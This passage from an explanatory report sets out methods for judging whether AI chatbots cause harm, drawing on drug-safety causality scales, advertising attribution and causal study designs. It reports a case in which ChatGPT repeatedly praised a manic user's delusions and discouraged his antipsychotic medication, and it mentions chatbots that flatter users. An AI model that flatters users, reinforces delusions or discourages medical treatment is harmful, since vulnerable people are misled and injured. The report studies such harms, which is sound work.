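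The studies aren't fully independent either. The Human Line Project provided some of the 19 logs and all 185 reports, and some of the people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied had also appeared in the press. One person's experience could therefore appear as a news story, a survey response and a chat log, and be mistaken for three pieces of evidence. The project removed identifying details before sharing the data, which protected the people involved but makes duplicates hard to find.

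Moore and colleagues want AI companies to share anonymised records of suspected harm with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which the conversation was worrying but nobody reported an injury. These cases would be particularly useful because they could supply some of the missing comparison group.

### Judging cause in a single case

Drug safety experts also judge whether a product caused one particular patient's illness. Many use a scale from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, known as WHO-UMC. It was made for drugs, but researchers have adapted it to other treatments, as in *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture*, which defines the main categories roughly as follows:

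| Category | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, other causes are excluded, and the problem returns when the patient is exposed again |
| Probable or likely | The timing fits, other causes are excluded, and the problem eases when the exposure stops |
| Possible | The timing fits, but something else could also explain the problem |
| Unlikely | The timing fits poorly and nothing else supports a link |

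Two more categories cover cases with too little information to judge, one for when more data may come and one for when it won't.

A case from London shows how the scale would work for a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who took magic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the next week he slept about five hours in total, became euphoric and talked intensively with ChatGPT. He came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it. His partner and a friend took him to an emergency department, where he refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and cited the chatbot's advice.

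Doctors detained him for treatment. He accepted olanzapine after admission, and the ward's care plan banned ChatGPT. Within two weeks he was sleeping normally and his grandiose ideas had lessened. He later spent six weeks in a private hospital, where he stopped the olanzapine against advice and still recovered.

"Did the chatbot cause this?" is really several questions, and the answer differs between them. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the likelier cause of the episode and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. Applying the WHO-UMC definitions to their account gives:

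| Suspected effect | Evidence for it | Other explanations | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT started the episode | He used it heavily that week | He took several drugs before the conversation began | Unlikely, or possible at most |
| ChatGPT strengthened his delusions | It praised them repeatedly, and he later said it had amplified his ideas | The drugs and almost no sleep | Possible |
| ChatGPT led him to refuse olanzapine | It discouraged the drug, and he gave its advice as a reason | Mania often makes people think they need no treatment | Possible |

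The third effect has the best evidence, because the transcript contains the advice and the patient acted on it soon afterwards. It still doesn't qualify as "probable", because his illness could have led him to refuse anyway. He refused again at the private hospital, and Shah and Morrin mention no chatbot advice that time.

His recovery doesn't help to separate the causes, because he stopped taking recreational drugs, lost access to ChatGPT, entered hospital, began medication and caught up on sleep at about the same time. Going further up the scale would require exposing him to the chatbot again to see if the delusions returned, which no doctor could justify. Such evidence is rare for drugs too. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, found that only 0.4% of the FDA's reports for 2024 described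 a problem that returned on re-exposure.

Without the transcript, doctors would have had to base this judgement on only the patient's memory of what ChatGPT wrote while he was manic. The transcript let them confirm that the chatbot explained his condition as an awakening that others might mistake for mania. It also contains evidence in the chatbot's favour, such as advice to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. The patient never asked for agreement or praise in that conversation, though he might have in another one that Shah and Morrin didn't have.

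A transcript also allows a different kind of re-exposure. Researchers can't make the patient ill again, but they can send the same messages to the same model, or a newer one, and see whether it repeats the bad advice. The patient tried something similar after he recovered, and another company's model suggested he speak to a doctor. Replaying the messages can show that a fault is repeatable and whether an update has fixed it, but not whether the patient would have taken the olanzapine if ChatGPT had told him to.

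Few cases will have such a full record, so most chatbot cases will probably be rated "possible", the category that assessors find hardest. In the study by Ha and colleagues, three experts agreed well enough on a trial set of drug cases only after discussing how to interpret the criteria. The best AI model in the study recognised about 90% of the "unlikely" cases but only 28% of the "possible" ones. A company that used a model to sort incoming chatbot reports would therefore still need people to read most of the reports that matter.

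### Where chatbots differ from drugs

Unlike a drug, ChatGPT can change from one day to the next while keeping its name, because OpenAI can replace the model behind it. Suppose an update doubles the share of reports that mention delusions from 1% to 2%, and the company withdraws it after a month. If the chatbot receives equal numbers of reports each month, the share for the whole year will be about 1.08%, and nobody screening annual totals will notice. Reports would have to include the model version or, because most users don't know it, at least the exact date so that the company could look it up. On the other hand, when the date of an update is known, analysts can compare reports from the weeks before and after it, which they can seldom do with drugs.

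Dose is even harder to define. A drug's dose might be 20 milligrams a day, but a chatbot user's could be the number of messages, the hours, the months or the amount of flattery. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of published cases, describes one group of patients' use as repeated, prolonged and immersive, with its intensity "not systematically quantified". The spirals that Morrin describes can last for weeks, so counting messages on the worst day might miss most of the exposure.

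Even a perfect measure of dose would be hard to interpret. More harm at higher doses of a drug is evidence that the drug is responsible, since a doctor usually sets the dose. Chatbot users decide how much to use the chatbot, and illness can lead them to use it more. For example, someone who is manic and awake at night has more time to type and fewer people to talk to. Heavy use would then be associated with severe symptoms even if the chatbot had no effect on those symptoms.

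Disproportionality analysis also requires everyone to use the same terms, and there is no equivalent of MedDRA for harm from AI. The Danish team, Morrin and colleagues, and Moore and colleagues each devised their own categories. If one company files a case under "delusion" and another files the same kind of case under "emotional dependence", the first will seem to have a particular problem with delusions. MedDRA's existing terms for psychiatric symptoms could be used for some of these harms, but it has no terms for what the chatbot did, such as endorsing a false belief or discouraging treatment, or for losing one's savings on bad advice. Some laws now require AI companies to report certain serious incidents, but the reports will be difficult to compare until the companies agree on terms.

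The largest difference is that so many people use chatbots. Morrin and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million. Suppose a country has 25 million regular chatbot users, and 2 in every 10,000 adults have a first episode of psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to AI. About 5,000 users would then become ill every year even if chatbots were harmless, and many would have used one shortly before. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This indicates how many people a harmful chatbot might affect, but doesn't measure how many became ill because of one.

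Widespread use weakens the screening method too. The FDA can compare a drug with thousands of others that work in different ways, so an unusual harm stands out. Chatbots are much more alike. If all of them flattered their users and all caused delusions equally often, delusions would make up the same share of reports on each, and every chatbot would have a PRR of 1.0. To find that harm, researchers would need to compare the medical records of people who use chatbots with those of people who use them much less or not at all.

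## Dividing credit for an outcome with the methods of advertising

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about the side effects of a medicine and then stops taking it. He may also have searched the web and talked to his sister. Even if researchers link the conversation to his pharmacy's records, they still have to decide how much the chatbot contributed to his decision. Advertisers have a similar problem, because a shopper may see several ads before buying. They use *attribution*, a rule for dividing credit for an outcome among the contacts that came before it. They have also run hundreds of experiments to test how well this credit reflects an ad's incremental effect, and have usually found that it reflects it poorly.

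### From an ad in ChatGPT to a purchase

OpenAI sells ads in ChatGPT and uses the current conversation to choose which one to show (OpenAI, *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*). Suppose a woman asks about running with sore knees and clicks an ad for cushioned shoes. OpenAI adds an identifier for that click to the address of the shop's page (OpenAI, *Conversion Measurement*). The shop has installed OpenAI's tracking code, called a pixel, which saves the identifier in a cookie, a small file in her browser. This cookie lasts 30 days, and a second one, which holds a random code for the browser, lasts up to 365 days (OpenAI, *Measurement Pixel*).

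If she buys the shoes a week later, the pixel sends OpenAI a dated record of the order and the click identifier. Advertisers call the action they want, here the purchase, a *conversion*. OpenAI's *Conversions API* describes how the shop can also report conversions from its own server. OpenAI accepts sales made in a physical store or by phone this way if the seller reports them within seven days.

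The identifier is missing if she clicked the ad on her phone and bought on her laptop. The pixel can then hash the contact details she types into the shop's order form and send the hashes to OpenAI, which can try to match the purchase to an ad. OpenAI made this the default for new pixels and scheduled it for existing ones in August 2026, unless the shop opted out. If this matching also fails, OpenAI may use patterns in other purchases to estimate how many unmatched purchases followed an ad, and the reported total can include those estimates.

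The last part of the method is a time window. According to OpenAI's help page *Measure Results*, advertisers can count purchases made within 7, 14 or 30 days of a click, and can choose to add those made within a day of seeing an ad without clicking. *ChatGPT Ads gains view-through conversions with a fixed 1-day window* (Rijo, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI kept the purchases made without a click out of the main figure when it introduced the one-day count. According to the help page, that figure now includes them if the advertiser turns the one-day window on, so a shop's reported conversions could have risen without any increase in purchases.

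### Last-contact credit and Shapley values

OpenAI gives all the credit for a purchase to the last eligible contact. To see how this rule would assign credit for a harm, suppose that 2% of people who only ask a chatbot about a medicine's side effects stop taking it, compared with 4% of people who only search the web and 5% of people who do both. For now, assume that nobody stops without consulting either.

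Of 10,000 people who both search the web and ask the chatbot, 500 stop. Last-contact credit assigns all five percentage points to whichever source came last. The chatbot therefore gets nearly all the blame if most people search first and then ask it to make sense of what they found, but almost none if most ask it first and then check its answer on the web. This happens even if the chatbot's answers have the same influence in both cases.

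The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, doesn't depend on who happened to come last. It considers every order in which the contacts could be added and averages what each one contributes:

| Order | Points added by the chatbot | Points added by search |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, then search | 2 | 3 |
| Search, then chatbot | 1 | 4 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 1.5 | 3.5 |

With only two sources, the chatbot's share is:

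½ × (rate with chatbot alone − rate with neither) + ½ × (rate with both − rate with search alone)

The Shapley value divides credit more sensibly, but it still doesn't measure the incremental effect. It credits the chatbot with 150 of the 500 people who stopped. If the chatbot had not existed and everyone had still searched the web, 400 would have stopped, so the chatbot's incremental effect is 100. Removing search and keeping the chatbot would have prevented 300 cases. The remaining 100 people would have stopped after consulting either source alone, and the Shapley value splits them evenly between the two.

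The Shapley shares also depend on the assumption that nobody stops unprompted. If 1% of people would have stopped without consulting anything, the shares fall to 1 and 3 points. Last-contact credit still assigns all 5 points, because it does not subtract outcomes that would have happened anyway.

A harder problem is estimating the 2%, 4% and 5% correctly. If they come from ordinary logs, the people who consulted both sources may already have been the most worried, and the Shapley value would then divide up a number that was already wrong.

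### Ads that eBay did not need

eBay used to pay search engines to show its ad to people who typed the company's own name. Many of them clicked it and bought something, so the ads earned plenty of last-contact credit. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, describe what happened when eBay switched these ads off: 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free link to eBay in the ordinary search results. The ads had been getting credit for people who were already on their way.

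Ads for searches that didn't mention eBay seemed more likely to bring in new business. eBay tested them by stopping its Google search ads in about 30% of the 210 US media markets and keeping them running elsewhere. Sales barely changed. The estimated return on the advertising was −63%, whereas conventional estimates made without an experiment were above 1,000%. New and infrequent customers responded to the ads, but eBay spent most of the money on frequent customers, who would have bought anyway.

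Someone who has already decided to stop a medicine and asks a chatbot how to do it is much like the shopper who types "eBay" into a search engine. Because the conversation comes just before the outcome, any rule based on timing will give the conversation credit for it.

### Adjusting for 5,000 characteristics

With enough data about each person, analysts might be able to measure an ad's effect by comparing people who saw it with otherwise similar people who didn't. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* that the eBay test couldn't check this because it compared whole markets. They used 15 Facebook campaigns from 2015, with 500 million observations in all, in which Facebook had randomly assigned individual users. They estimated each campaign's effect from the random assignment, then by several methods that ignored it and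 adjusted for users' characteristics instead.

In half of the campaigns, the adjusted estimates of the rise in purchases were off by a factor of three, usually too high. People who spend more time online see more ads and also buy more online. Facebook's system also aims ads at people it predicts will buy, and rival advertisers' bids affect who sees which ad.

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the test with two methods on 663 Facebook trials, using more than 5,000 characteristics per user. *Propensity score matching* compares people who had similar estimated chances of seeing the ad. *Double machine learning* predicts both exposure and purchase from the characteristics, then looks for a relationship between the parts of each that the predictions don't explain. The table gives the median *lift*, the percentage by which the ads raised an outcome above what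 it would have been without them.

| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For final steps, even the better method's median estimate was nearly five times too high. Gordon and colleagues attribute this mainly to the data. Facebook auctions each ad space, and the details of the auction determine who sees which ad, but ad platforms typically don't keep all of those details. The methods also did worse on campaigns aimed at people who had probably dealt with the advertiser before, many of whom would have bought anyway.

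A chatbot company has a similar gap in its data, because it knows what a user asked but often not what made them ask, such as a new pain or a relative's remark. And people who ask about chest pain, like those returning customers, are already more likely than most to have the outcome. The comparison is limited, though, because ads have small effects that other differences between people can easily hide. If a chatbot told people to take ten times the correct dose of a medicine, the harm would probably show up even in a poorly adjusted study.

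### How weakly a large trial measures a small effect

Randomisation removes the bias, but the estimate can still be too imprecise to be useful. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 large experiments with US retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, yet the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. At that width, a campaign that seemed to break even could plausibly have lost half its cost or made a 50% profit.

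Purchases vary so much from person to person that the standard deviation of sales is commonly ten times the average. Suppose customers spend $10 on average, with a standard deviation of $100, and an ad costs 10 cents per person. If the shop keeps half of each sale as profit, the ad has to raise average spending by 20 cents to pay for itself. With a million people who see the ad and a million who don't, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about plus or minus 28 cents, so even two million people aren't enough to distinguish an ad that pays for itself from one that does nothing.

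Rare harms are even noisier. If 6 people in 10,000 arrive at hospital dangerously late, the standard deviation is about 41 times the average. Suppose a chatbot raises the rate from 4 in 10,000 to 6, as in one version of the earlier chest-pain example. A trial would need about 196,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. In that hypothetical country, 100,000 people a year ask about chest pain, so recruiting enough people would take nearly four years even if all of them enrolled.

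A larger effect could be detected with far fewer people. If the chatbot raised the rate tenfold, to 40 in 10,000, about 3,000 people in each group would be enough.

### Holdout groups and ghost ads

Large advertising platforms now offer experiments as an alternative to credit rules. The platform randomly sets aside a *holdout group* that never sees the campaign. Gordon and colleagues explain that at Facebook, if the shoe shop wins the auction to reach someone in that group, the system shows that person the runner-up's ad. The holdout group therefore sees what it would have seen if the shop had not advertised. The pixel records purchases by both groups, whether or not anyone clicks.

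Most people in a trial may never come across the ad, and their purchases add noise. Suppose each group has a million people, 100,000 of whom would see the ad, and the ad raises their purchases from 1,000 to 1,100. If the other 900,000 people in each group also buy at a 1% rate, the totals will be about 10,100 purchases with the ad and 10,000 without it. The difference is still 100 purchases, but its standard deviation from chance alone is about 141, which would hide the ad's effect. Comparing only the people who would see the ad reduces the standard deviation to about 45.

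It is hard to identify the people in the holdout group who would have seen the ad, since nobody showed it to them. An older method is to show the holdout group a public service announcement and record who sees it. But someone has to pay for the announcement, and a system that picks an audience to suit each ad may show the announcement to different people than it would have shown the ad. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) proposes a cheaper method. Whenever the platform would have shown the campaign's ad to someone in the holdout group, it records a "ghost ad" and shows them something else. Analysts then compare the people who saw the ad with the people who have a recorded ghost ad.

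Johnson and colleagues tried this with an online retailer's ads and found that the ads raised website visits by 17.2% and purchases by 10.5%. They estimate that an advertiser can get the same precision for a tenth of the cost or less. Their paper *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (2017) analysed 432 experiments on Google's ad network and found a median lift of 17% for visits and 8% for conversions. So ads often work, but their effects are much smaller than the adjusted estimates at Facebook would have suggested.

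An AI company could use ghost records to test a new rule that makes its chatbot urge people with certain symptoms to seek care at once. It could turn the rule on for a random half of users and, for the other half, record each conversation in which the rule would have applied. Researchers would then need outcomes, such as heart attacks, only for people who described those symptoms, not for the millions who asked about other things.

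*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working with outside firms to explore experiments that compare geographic areas, as eBay did, for its own ads. In the early results it gives, WeightWatchers' cost per new customer was 15.3% lower on ChatGPT than on its paid search ads, but that figure is based on attribution, which may count people who would have joined anyway. For another company, Dose, a measurement firm reported a statistically significant lift, which is evidence that the ads had an effect.

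### What carries over from purchases to harms

OpenAI has the conversation in which an ad appeared, and it receives a dated record of what the person did afterwards on someone else's website, in a shop or on the phone. This largely solves the technical problem of linking a chat to a later purchase, but only OpenAI can use the full link. OpenAI says in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* that it gives advertisers measurements without conversations or personal details. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that the company has no plans to break results down by prompt.

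The same system couldn't be used to collect data on harms, because OpenAI's rules forbid it. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026) bar sellers from sending anything that could identify a person's physical or mental health, financial distress or status as a victim of crime. A pharmacy couldn't report that a customer had stopped collecting heart medicine, and a bank couldn't report that a customer had been defrauded. OpenAI's *Ad Tools DPA* also bars sellers from giving an event a name that hints at such things. These rules are good for advertising, since few people would want sellers to pass on their diagnoses, but a study of harm would need a separate channel with much stronger safeguards. OpenAI also tries to keep ads out of sensitive conversations and away from emotionally vulnerable users, so many of the most worrying chats would produce no ad click to trace.

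Shops could report some milder bad outcomes, such as returned goods, through the existing channel because they can define their own events. But returns would be evidence about the advertised product, and OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

Purchases are unusually easy to observe. Sellers want to know whether their ads work, so they install tracking code and send the records to the ad platform, and their checkout pages mark the exact moment of purchase. A hospital gains little by telling an AI company about a patient's later heart attack. An ad's link can also carry a click identifier to the seller's site, but when a chatbot tells someone to rest, no such code passes from the conversation to the hospital, so researchers have to match the two records by other means.

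A company that sells ads benefits from a generous credit rule, because every extra conversion makes its ads look better, but the same company would benefit from a strict rule if it were accused of causing harm. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a medicine on Monday, searches the web on Tuesday, calls a nurse on Wednesday and stops taking the medicine that night. A one-day window, or a rule that credits only the last contact, would give the chatbot no share of the credit, even if its answer led to everything that followed. Whoever studies such cases should choose the window and the method before seeing the outcomes, and the company should not make that choice.

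## Testing whether the AI caused the outcome

Credit rules don't measure how much an AI changed an outcome, so researchers need a comparison group for its users. The obvious group, people in the linked records who didn't use the AI, can give a badly wrong estimate even when every link is correct.

### How a harmless chatbot can look dangerous

Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone's health. When people first ask it about a certain illness, 60% of them already have symptoms, compared with 10% of people who never ask. Over the next year, the illness puts 5% of people with symptoms in hospital, but only 0.1% of people without them. The risk in each group is:

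users: (0.6 × 5%) + (0.4 × 0.1%) = 3.04%

non-users: (0.1 × 5%) + (0.9 × 0.1%) = 0.59%

Users appear about five times as likely as non-users to end up in hospital, even though the chatbot had no effect. This is because people with symptoms were more likely both to use the chatbot and to go to hospital. A larger study would find the same misleading ratio with a narrower confidence interval, which would make the result more convincing.

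*Reverse causation* is a related problem, in which the outcome leads to the AI use. A man who has become lonely may start talking to a chatbot every night, and a survey that measures his loneliness and his chatbot use on the same day can't show which came first. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that when someone grows more isolated while using an assistant, their use of it may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both.

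Two studies by one team suggest how much the order of measurement can matter. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues surveyed 20,847 people once, in spring 2025, for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026). People who used AI at least daily had 29% higher odds of moderate or worse depressive symptoms than non-users, after adjustment for age, income and similar characteristics. Daily users scored about one point higher on a 27-point scale.

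*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used earlier surveys that had questioned some people more than once, arranging the data to imitate a randomised trial with AI use recorded at the start and symptoms later. The difference in score change between frequent users and other people was −0.18 points, with a confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.59. That would exclude a one-point rise relative to other people, but only 16.3% of the original 19,099 people returned for the follow-up.

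Such losses matter most when people leave for reasons connected with both the AI and the outcome. Imagine a trial in which 1,000 people get a chatbot that has no effect on depression and another 1,000 don't. In each group, 100 people become depressed. Half the depressed chatbot users stop answering surveys, as do 10% of the other chatbot users. In the group without the chatbot, 10% stop answering, whether or not they are depressed. The researchers then find depression in 50 of the 860 remaining chatbot users (5.8%) and 90 of the 900 people remaining in the other group (10%), so the chatbot seems to prevent more than 40% of cases.

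*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, for about a year. Only 439 of the 1,182 users returned. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates who was likely to return and adjusts the results to match. This is better than making no correction, but it relies on assumptions about the missing users that nobody can check without finding them.

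### Designs from strongest to weakest

The designs in this table all try to find a fairer comparison, and the strongest come first.

| Design | What has to be true | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised access | Chance alone decides who can use the AI | People drop out or use another AI |
| Randomised encouragement | The invitation affects the outcome only by changing AI use | Few people accept |
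| Staged rollout | Early and late groups would otherwise have changed alike | The company starts with unusual users |
| Outages, bans and withdrawals | Nothing else relevant changed at the same time | Users switch tools, or another event intervenes |
| People compared with themselves | Nothing else changed in their lives when their AI use did | A personal crisis changes both |
| Adjusted comparison | The data contain every important difference between users and non-users | The reason for asking is missing |

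The ranking is only a guide, because a trial that loses most of its participants could well be less reliable than a study of a sudden outage.

### Randomised access

Random assignment makes groups alike on average, including in ways nobody measured. A hospital can randomise access to its own chatbot, as one in China has done. Randomising access to ChatGPT is harder because most people who want it already have it, and a trial that gave it to new users wouldn't measure its effect on established ones.

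In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to stop for $40 a week. They randomly assigned each person to give up AI for either 14 days or one day, and used software to block more than thirty AI assistants. Having the comparison group give up AI for a day made it harder for participants to guess what the researchers expected, and less likely that one group would drop out of the study more often than the other.

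Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect that would move an average person past about four in every 100 others. The group also reported more in-person contact, and some participants wrote that they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. There was no significant change in mood or broader wellbeing. Since 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, even practical use may displace some human contact.

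Participants knew they had given up AI and rated their own loneliness, so their expectations could account for part of the effect. People who depend heavily on a chatbot may also have refused the $40. Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness had grown to 0.16, but by then 76% of the two-week group and only 66% of the one-day group were still responding.

The choice of comparison group matters too. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group talked to a companion chatbot for three weeks while the other played word games. Because both groups had a daily task, the routine couldn't explain a difference between them.

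*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a trial of an AI wellbeing tool at several universities. Students became less lonely over the term whether or not they had the tool, so without a comparison group, the tool would have appeared to cause the whole improvement. Loneliness fell faster among students with the tool, and by week six their positive mood was 0.33 standard deviations higher. This result is compatible with the finding by Zhao and colleagues, because a tool built to support students is a very different exposure from a general assistant used mostly for work.

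### The OpenAI and MIT studies of 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of ChatGPT and emotional wellbeing. One examined ordinary use, and the other was a randomised trial. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary OpenAI wrote with MIT, says the study of ordinary use covered nearly 40 million interactions. The full report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), specifies about 36 million automated classifications of just over 3 million conversations.

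The study of ordinary use focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. It compared a random sample of voice users with people who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest on at least one day. A model was used to detect emotional signs in their conversations, such as users seeking support or the chatbot calling them by a pet name. For most heavy users, most of these signs appeared rarely or never, but for a few, they appeared in over half of their conversations.

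OpenAI also linked 4,076 survey responses to users' accounts. About 400 respondents had enough English conversations to analyse, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more signs of emotion in their conversations. When the researchers followed heavy users over time, they found a small group whose conversations were becoming more emotional, but they couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives had caused the change.

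The trial recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants received a new ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or no set topic, which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

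On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, but they spent less time with others. Since everyone used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, only how one version of the experience compared with another.

One of the differences between versions described in the early reports was that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after adjusting for time spent, as Phang and colleagues reported. But participants chose how long to talk after they knew which version they had, and the version probably influenced that choice, since the engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users. Someone who talks to a dull voice for an hour a day may be much lonelier than someone who talks to a charming one for just as long. Adjusting for time therefore compares different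 kinds of people and loses the benefit of randomisation.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effects of the assigned conditions, according to its updated abstract. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they used.

This second finding attracted attention as evidence that heavy use does harm, but the researchers hadn't randomised how much people used ChatGPT. They adjusted for people's starting scores, but that doesn't account for later events. Someone whose relationship ends in week two, for example, might talk to the chatbot more and be lonelier by week four because of the breakup. For dependence and problematic use, the starting scores were collected at the end of the first week, so they already included any effect of using ChatGPT that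 week.

The lack of an effect from the assigned versions doesn't show that ChatGPT is safe either. Most participants chatted for little more than the required five minutes a day, far less than the months of nightly conversation in many reports of delusions. Over 60% of the recruits didn't finish, and averages from small groups can hide harm to a few vulnerable people.

A trial that randomised how much people used an AI would better test whether heavy use does harm. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) came closer to this by randomising how strongly an AI sought a relationship with people over a month. The relationship-seeking versions lifted mood temporarily but brought no lasting benefit to wellbeing. However, the study did not randomise who had a single session and who had a month of them.

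### Randomised encouragement

A company that can't withhold its chatbot can still randomly invite some people to use it. Suppose it invites half of a large group to try a symptom checker. Of those invited, 30% use it and 2.2% visit an emergency department within a month. Of the others, 10% use it and 2.0% visit one within a month.

The *intention-to-treat effect* is the average effect of being offered the AI, whether or not people use it. Here it is 0.2 percentage points. The effect of using the tool is larger, because the invitation changed the behaviour of only 20% of people:

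effect among people persuaded to use it = difference in outcome ÷ difference in use = 0.2 ÷ 0.20 = 1 percentage point

This calculation assumes that the invitation affects outcomes only by changing AI use. An invitation that begins "Worried about your heart?" might send someone straight to a doctor, and the calculation would wrongly attribute that visit to the symptom checker. The result also applies only to people who used the tool because they were invited. Heavy users, who would have used it anyway, may respond differently.

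### Staged rollouts

Companies often release a new model to some users before others. If the order is random, the release works as a randomised trial until the last group receives the model. If paying customers go first, researchers can't assume that the early and late groups have the same risks, but they can compare how much each group changes, a method called *difference-in-differences*. If reports of insomnia rise from 50 to 65 per 10,000 users in the early group and from 50 to 60 in the group still waiting, the estimated effect is 15 − 10 = 5 per 10,000. This estimate is right only if reports would have risen equally in both groups without the new model.

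The same method works when a change reaches everyone at once but affects some places more. The US introduced a short number, 988, for its suicide crisis line in July 2022. *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* compared states by how many calls they had previously failed to answer. The service improved most in the states that had missed the most calls, but the researchers couldn't detect a fall in suicide deaths. Likewise, logs might show a chatbot sending more people to a crisis line without a detectable effect on deaths.

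### Bans, outages and withdrawn models

Sometimes an event outside users' control cuts off their access to an AI, which gives researchers a *natural experiment*. Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared 88,022 software developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. It estimates that losing ChatGPT reduced Italian developers' output (new projects, saved changes and proposed changes) by 6.4%.

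In an earlier study, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the four days before the ban with its first four days. They found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of work, and less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues, however, found that beginners' output gained most from having it. They argue that four days is too short because software work runs in longer cycles. That is reasonable, but a longer window also allows more time for other events to affect developers' work. Only one of the three countries had a ban, so even a sample of 88,022 developers does little to rule out some other event that slowed work across Italy that month.

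Some Italians could also have reached ChatGPT through a VPN, which hides a user's location, or switched to another AI. Bonabi and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it had little effect. If it did happen, their figure probably understates the effect of losing AI altogether.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) used the same ban to compare Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban, and their accuracy fell. The effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing. This pattern is further evidence that the ban caused the changes, because an unrelated event in Italy would be unlikely to affect those analysts most.

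Outages are shorter but more frequent. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) uses them to test whether investors rely on ChatGPT. Lee reports in *Accounting for AI in the stock market* that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% lower than average during eight major outages between February and August 2023. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He used 21 full outages from 2023 and 2024 to test whether ChatGPT leads small investors to make the same trades.

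An outage makes a good experiment if its timing is unrelated to the outcome. This condition would fail if ChatGPT tended to crash on busy days when markets were also unusual. Outages have probably also become less informative now that more people can switch to other AI tools. An outage of a few hours can reveal an effect on trading, but not on a delusion that takes months to develop.

Permanently withdrawing a model would be more useful for studying slower harms. In August 2025, OpenAI abruptly replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default, and *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treated the change as a natural experiment on users' attachment to a model. A study of psychiatric admissions around that date would be harder to interpret. OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), so the people who kept it may well have been among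 the most attached. Losing a model they regarded as a friend could also distress users, so a rise in admissions after the switch wouldn't show that GPT-5 was more harmful.

*The GPT-4o Shock* recommends replacing a model gradually, with a short period in which both the old and new models are available. Switching users over in random order would also help researchers test whether the change caused an outcome. Letting users choose between the models would not help with this, because the most attached users would stay with the old one.

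Researchers can check such a study by repeating the calculation for dates on which nothing happened. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) did this for ChatGPT's launch. The estimates for the false dates centred on zero, and their range included the estimate for the real launch, so the apparent change at launch was no larger than ordinary variation. The researchers also declined to attribute a later change to ChatGPT, partly because search engines had begun to summarise answers and show Reddit threads more prominently, which could raise or lower the number of posts.

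### When the same question gets different answers

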